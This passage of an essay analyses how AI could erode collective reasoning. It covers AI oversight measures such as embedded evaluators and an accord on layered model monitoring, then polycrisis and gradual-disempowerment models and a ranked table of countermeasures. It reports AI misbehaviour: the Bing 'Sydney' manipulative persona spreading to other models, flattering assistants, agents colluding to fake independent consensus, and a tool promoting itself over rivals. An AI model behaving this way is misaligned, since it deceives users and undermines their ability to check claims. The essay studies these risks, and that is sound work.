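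In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, and that the safety standards it wants others to copy are still far too weak. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports an outside finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

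Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove certain confidential details.

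METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust as a result. Embedded evaluators might still be the first outsiders to learn that a company head was preparing a decisive command. Amodei wants them to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, which would let them warn others about the command but not block it.

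The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September, covers ordinary AI systems despite its name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the president had ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator, and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for overseeing it all.

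Six technology executives signed the AI accord with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court, and that the head of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord also provides for no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a largely positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

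None of these measures determines who may give a decisive command or what they must do first. Pacing could give people more time to decide, and Amodei wants some of that time used for public deliberation about how society uses AI. Under the accord, companies are to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways". That wouldn't cover an attack the ministers ordered on their neighbour's army, because they would have intended it, and an auditor could still find that every control had worked. The accord could require both the directors' committee and keyholders outside the company to approve any order that people couldn't later undo. That would restrain a company head, but a similar rule would be needed to restrain a president who took control of the system.

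## How the scenarios reinforce one another and which steps to stop first

The six stories were set in separate countries, but one country could easily have all of these problems at once. Suppose the town below the dam rebuilds. Its people have learned that they can't tell whether a video is real, and they no longer trust the newspapers that printed the mining company's denials. They ask their AI assistants about the new dam instead, because the assistants are patient and usually agree with them. The town's engineer retires, and her replacement lets an assistant decide which clips are genuine. By the next election the voters can't agree on why the first dam failed, and they choose a minister who blames saboteurs. He relies on a single AI adviser and closes the dam inspectorate to save money.

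Because people distrusted the evidence, they turned to agreeable assistants. Delegation removed an independent checker, and confused voters chose a worse leader. Closing the inspectorate then left the town with even less evidence it could trust, so the process could start again.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the start of this process, in which people come to need verification more but trust it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI systems may gain influence over people who become attached to them or rely on their advice. Flattery and delegation could therefore both make a persuasion campaign easier.

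Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, conclude that persuasion, delegated thinking and feedback loops between people and AI probably amplify one another. There is less evidence for these links than for the separate steps. Experiments on persuasion, flattery and fakes have mostly measured one effect at a time, over minutes or weeks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) also notes that there is little evidence on how gradual harms from AI will develop.

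### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides the idea that AI could cause one into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the result will be bad enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales argues that this is plausible enough to investigate, but does not claim it is likely.

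His case for the second claim is that some harms weaken a society's ability to respond to all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unrest: if AI increases unemployment and inequality, people who see no way into the elite may try to overthrow it, and the conflict weakens the government.
- Exhaustion: dealing with one harm uses up the people and money needed for the next. At its peaks, Covid left British health services with little spare capacity.
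- Elite inaction: people who can pay for private hospitals and gated estates notice less of the harm and have less reason to stop it.
- Poor information: false beliefs, distrust and rapid change make it hard to agree on what the problem is.

Only the last of these is directly about reasoning, but the others would damage collective reasoning too. Exhausted officials take longer to notice a hazard, and a frightened, divided public finds it harder to act together.

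Bales accepts that interactions can also help. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, AI might make governments more capable, and a polycrisis might make people warier of AI. He gives these possibilities little weight because he is studying how things could go badly wrong, so we can't tell from his paper whether crises more often reinforce or correct one another. History has examples of both. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, and many countries responded by requiring better tests of new drugs.

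He tentatively suggests preventing extreme concentrations of power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate when challenges arise. The second would help against harms nobody has predicted.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any obvious crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in that position.

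Ruinous beliefs would also be less likely to die out if AI systems could sustain them without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, early example of a pattern that spread through AI models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative persona named Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar persona in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but nobody had planned for it to spread.

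Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government may fail to correct a harmful economy, and voters may fail to correct a harmful government, because influence runs in both directions. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who lose their jobs, they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The paper proposes ways to measure and slow the process but says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

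Gradual disempowerment and collective irrationality would make each other worse, although they are different problems, because people who reason well together could still lose their influence. People who can't agree on evidence are unlikely to organise to keep their influence, and rulers who don't need the public have little reason to keep it well informed. The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, which hasn't happened. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, so a long fall in that share would be a useful warning.

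### When bad judgement prevents its own repair

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that both good and bad judgement tend to reinforce themselves. People with accurate information can tell which new sources and tools deserve their trust, while people with bad information may choose tools that mislead them further. Lukas Finnveden earlier made a similar argument in Forethought's *Project ideas*. Cults are an extreme case of bad judgement reinforcing itself. Many tell members to cut contact with doubting relatives, and Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

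AI adds two feedback loops. Models can learn one another's mistakes, as in the hospital story. Early assistants also shape what people expect, which affects what companies can sell later. A farmer like Marta, who is used to praise, might find an honest assistant rude and switch back to her old one.

Forethought concedes that several forces work against collective delusion. Deceiving a whole society takes a lot of work, and helpers become harder to find as the lies get bigger. People stop trusting bad sources and invent new ways to check claims. They also won't believe everything, and events or foreign newspapers eventually contradict what they have been told. These forces ended many past delusions, but AI could weaken all of them by replacing the human helpers, changing the information people receive faster than they can adapt, and filtering out the foreign newspapers.

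Improvement could reinforce itself as well. If it becomes hard to fake where a recording came from, liars gain less by trying. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* argues that societies already reason worse than their technology would allow, for political and social reasons that may not be inevitable. Forethought thinks it fairly likely that collective judgement will become much better or much worse than in the past, but gives no odds for either. The historical examples show that such loops exist but don't show how strong they are.

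### A simple model of lasting error

This formula is an illustration of how such loops work:

next year's error = a × this year's error + b

Here b is the amount of new error each year, and a is how much of this year's error carries over to the next. A country that corrects half its mistakes within a year has an a of 0.5, but a can be greater than 1 if mistakes produce further mistakes, for example because new AI models learn from them.

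Suppose b is 2. If a is 0.5, the error settles at 4, because at that level the country corrects 2 units a year and adds 2. If a is 0.9, the error settles at 20. If a is 1 or more, it grows without limit. The table compares two remedies, one that halves the new error and one that lowers a by 0.1.

| Value of a | Error with no remedy | After halving new error | After lowering a by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
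| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 1.05 | No limit | No limit | 40 |

Removing a source of error, such as a flattering assistant or an operation that mass-produces fakes, helps most in a country that corrects its mistakes well. But a country that corrects them badly gains more from restoring correction, for example by keeping experts who can check an AI's work. In the last row, halving the new error only slows the build-up. Starting from zero, the error would pass 100 after 37 years instead of 26.

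Bales is most worried about loops that weaken slowly or not at all each time round, which in the formula have an a close to 1 or above it. These loops are hard to recognise early. If two countries start with no error, one with an a of 0.5 and the other with an a of 0.9, both have an error of 2 after the first year, and they have errors of 3 and 3.8 after the second. They differ more clearly in how long a mistake lasts. After five years, a one-off extra error of 10 would have shrunk to 0.3 in the first country and 5.9 in the second. Researchers could estimate something like a by recording how long officials, textbooks and AI assistants keep repeating a claim after its source has withdrawn it.

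In real societies, a changes with the size of the error. If large errors alarm people into checking more, a will fall as the error grows, and the damage will level off. If large errors force inspectorates to close and experts to leave, a will rise, and a country that used to recover from its mistakes may stop recovering.

### Why the steps don't simply multiply

Breaking a story into steps suggests an easy way to compare measures. If a story has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of happening, the whole story has about a 3 percent chance. Halving the chance of any one step halves the total to about 1.6 percent, so it would make sense to start with whichever step is easiest to halve.

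But the steps often have the same causes. Suppose that each step has a 90 percent chance in the half of countries with weak institutions and a 10 percent chance in the half with strong ones. Each step still has an average chance of 50 percent. But the chance that every step happens is 59 percent where institutions are weak and almost zero where they are strong, so the average is about 30 percent, ten times the first estimate. These numbers are invented too, but they show that multiplying averages can give an estimate that is far too low.

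They also change which measures look best. A warning label that helps only where people trust the authorities would hardly reduce the total, because those are the strong countries, which were already safe. Strengthening institutions in half of the weak countries would halve the total.

One shared cause is training AI to please people immediately, which encourages flattery. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that loss of skill has the same cause, since an assistant trained to help immediately may leave its users less able later. Another shared cause is training models on similar data. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that AI agents could also collude to create a false consensus by publishing claims that seem to come from several independent sources.

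Blocking one route can also leave others open. If each of the six stories had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 47 percent. Preventing one story would only reduce that to 41 percent. Halving the chance of a step that all six share, such as an irreversible order going ahead without a proper check, would lower each story's chance to 5 percent and the chance of at least one to 26 percent.

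*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of an alternative route. Officials often treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares about the issue. Even if strict identity checks blocked every fake resident, AI could still write an excellent letter for every real one, so officials would know that each writer was real but not which ones cared. The paper also explains that this could weaken control over AI itself, because making AI safe requires working institutions that decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it.

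### Comparing the measures

The people at greatest risk usually can't remove the cause. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the experts considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and developers and those who govern AI the most responsible for reducing the risks.

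In the table, the stories are persuasion, flattery, fakes, delegation, advisers and speed. "Moderate" evidence means researchers have tested the measure or a similar one, and "weak" means the case for it rests mainly on reasoning.

| Measure | Step it blocks | Stories | Evidence | Who must act | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising flattery in training | The assistant learns to flatter | Flattery, advisers | Moderate: newer models do better on some tests | AI developers | Users prefer a flattering rival |
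| Slower political chatbots | AI out-persuades people | Persuasion | Moderate: short, slow messages removed the AI's lead over coached debaters | Lawmakers, platforms | Campaigns run more conversations at once |
| Signed recordings | Liars dismiss real evidence | Fakes | Weak: the signatures work, but their effect on trust is unclear | Camera makers, platforms | People disbelieve unsigned witnesses |
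| Verified anonymous accounts | AI accounts simulate agreement | Fakes, persuasion | Weak | Platforms, governments | Owners rent out their accounts |
| Notes that opposing camps approve | People stop checking | Fakes, persuasion | Moderate: people share a post less once it has a note | Platforms | Notes arrive too late |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Skills fade, leaders grow certain | Delegation, advisers | Moderate: people accepted less wrong advice | Employers, designers | Busy people type anything |
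| Paying some experts to work without AI | Shared errors become invisible | Delegation, speed | Weak | Governments, professions | Budgets get cut in quiet years |
| Testing models for shared mistakes | Shared errors become invisible | Delegation, advisers | Moderate: tests find such mistakes | Buyers, regulators | The best models share them |
| Protecting dissenters | Dissenters look ill-informed | Advisers | Weak | Governments, boards | Leaders reply and carry on |
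| Published forecasts | A bias shapes every option | Advisers, speed | Moderate on accuracy, weak on influence | Forecasters, journalists | Rare disasters rarely test them |
| Checking urgent claims first | Institutions act on old knowledge | Speed | Weak | Research bodies, laboratories | The sorting misses a vital claim |
| AI-assisted deliberation | Movements offer certainty | Speed, persuasion | Moderate: groups moved closer together | Governments | People agree on a false premise |
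| Waiting periods and several keyholders | A bad order goes ahead | All six | Weak | Governments, AI companies | Rivals hurry, or keyholders share an adviser |

Training AI models not to flatter users is a good place to start. A few companies could do it, tests for flattery already exist, and it addresses a cause that several scenarios share. If the training fails, the companies can try again with the next model.

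Keeping independent checkers is more urgent than the weak evidence suggests, because they take years to train. The engineer, the retired pharmacists, Ingrid and Petra all found errors that others had missed. It isn't certain that AI will leave societies without such people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse at critical thinking, but says that research hasn't yet established whether conversational AI causes people to keep handing over their thinking to it. Paying a few hundred checkers who turn out to be unnecessary would be a much smaller loss than needing them and having none.

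The evidence for safeguards on irreversible orders is also weak, but they are the only measure in the table that would help against a seventh scenario nobody has thought of. Work on them should start early because rival governments will need years to agree on them.

This ranking assumes that errors already last a long time. In a country that corrects its errors quickly, it would be better to start with whichever source produces the most new ones.

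### How protection can go wrong

Censorship is the most obvious danger. A government that removes false claims will remove some true ones, and people will then have trouble finding out which of the removed claims were true. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed the Covid virus was man-made. It stopped in May, when scientists and the US government were taking a laboratory origin more seriously, and the question is still disputed.

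A censor might halve the new error from 2 to 1, but also silence people who would have corrected the remaining errors, so that those errors last longer. If this raised *a* from 0.5 to 0.9, the total error in the formula would grow from 4 to 10, and the public would believe more false claims even though it heard fewer new ones each year.

Kulveit and colleagues see a further problem with asking the state to protect people from harmful AI-driven culture. Letting the government decide what people may say would give it unprecedented power over how they understand the world, at a time when it may be becoming less accountable to them. Giving voters more power over the government could make it more accountable, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to any damage AI has already done to voters' beliefs.

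A single official source of truth can do similar damage without banning anything. Everyone at Petra's ministry used the official handbook, so nobody noticed that it was four years out of date. Official sources are still useful in an emergency, when people need to know immediately which road is open. They are safer if the people who run them publish their evidence, say how confident they are and record corrections publicly.

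Someone can also take over a tool that people use to check claims. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) describes how an organisation with an agenda could build a tool that only looks neutral. Forethought thinks an honest but mediocre tool is perhaps the more likely danger. Such a tool could become popular before better ones exist, then recommend itself and disparage its rivals because its owner profits from every user. Forethought calls this trust lock-in.

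Even accurate warnings can do harm. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues reported experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which common measures against misinformation made people more sceptical of true information as well as false. The harm is greater when fakes are rare. Suppose a warning makes people reject an extra 30 percent of fakes and an extra 5 percent of genuine reports. If 100 of 10,000 reports are fake, people reject 30 more fakes and 495 more genuine reports. If half are fake, they reject 1,500 more fakes and 250 more genuine reports. A warning about a specific clip avoids most of this harm, so it is usually better than a general warning.

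### When tools are easy to build and trust is scarce

Checking tools may soon be easy to build. Forethought argues that AI models were too weak for many of these tools two years ago, and that the main obstacle now is that few people have worked seriously on them. As AI takes over more of that work, anyone with enough computing power could build a powerful tool quickly. The harder problems would then be gaining people's trust and telling whether a tool deserves it.

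This could remove an advantage that responsible organisations have today. A good misinformation tracker currently needs editors and subject experts, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Once a tracker mainly needs computing power, a mining company could make one as impressive as a newspaper's.

This matters more when people can't check the answers. Forethought worries less about forecasting tools, which can earn trust when their predictions prove right. It worries most about tools for philosophy and other conceptual work, which could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Using one AI to judge another doesn't solve the problem, since the judge could have the same fault.

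Forethought's suggestions include collecting examples of good human judgement now, because people won't be able to produce them much faster later. It also wants tools that outsiders can inspect, with records that people could use to settle disputes about which tool to trust. Well-meaning organisations with little money could publish tests of other people's tools, which would cost less than building their own and would put pressure on richer developers.

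It also recommends getting early tools into use before they are very good, which seems to invite the lock-in it warns about. It argues that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and that careful people shouldn't leave that advantage to careless ones. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if people can still switch when a better tool appears. To help with this, the first tool's makers could commit in advance to publishing its mistakes, letting users take their data elsewhere, and showing users how rival tools scored on the same questions. Showing rivals' scores would be the hardest of these promises to keep for a company that depended on the tool for its income.
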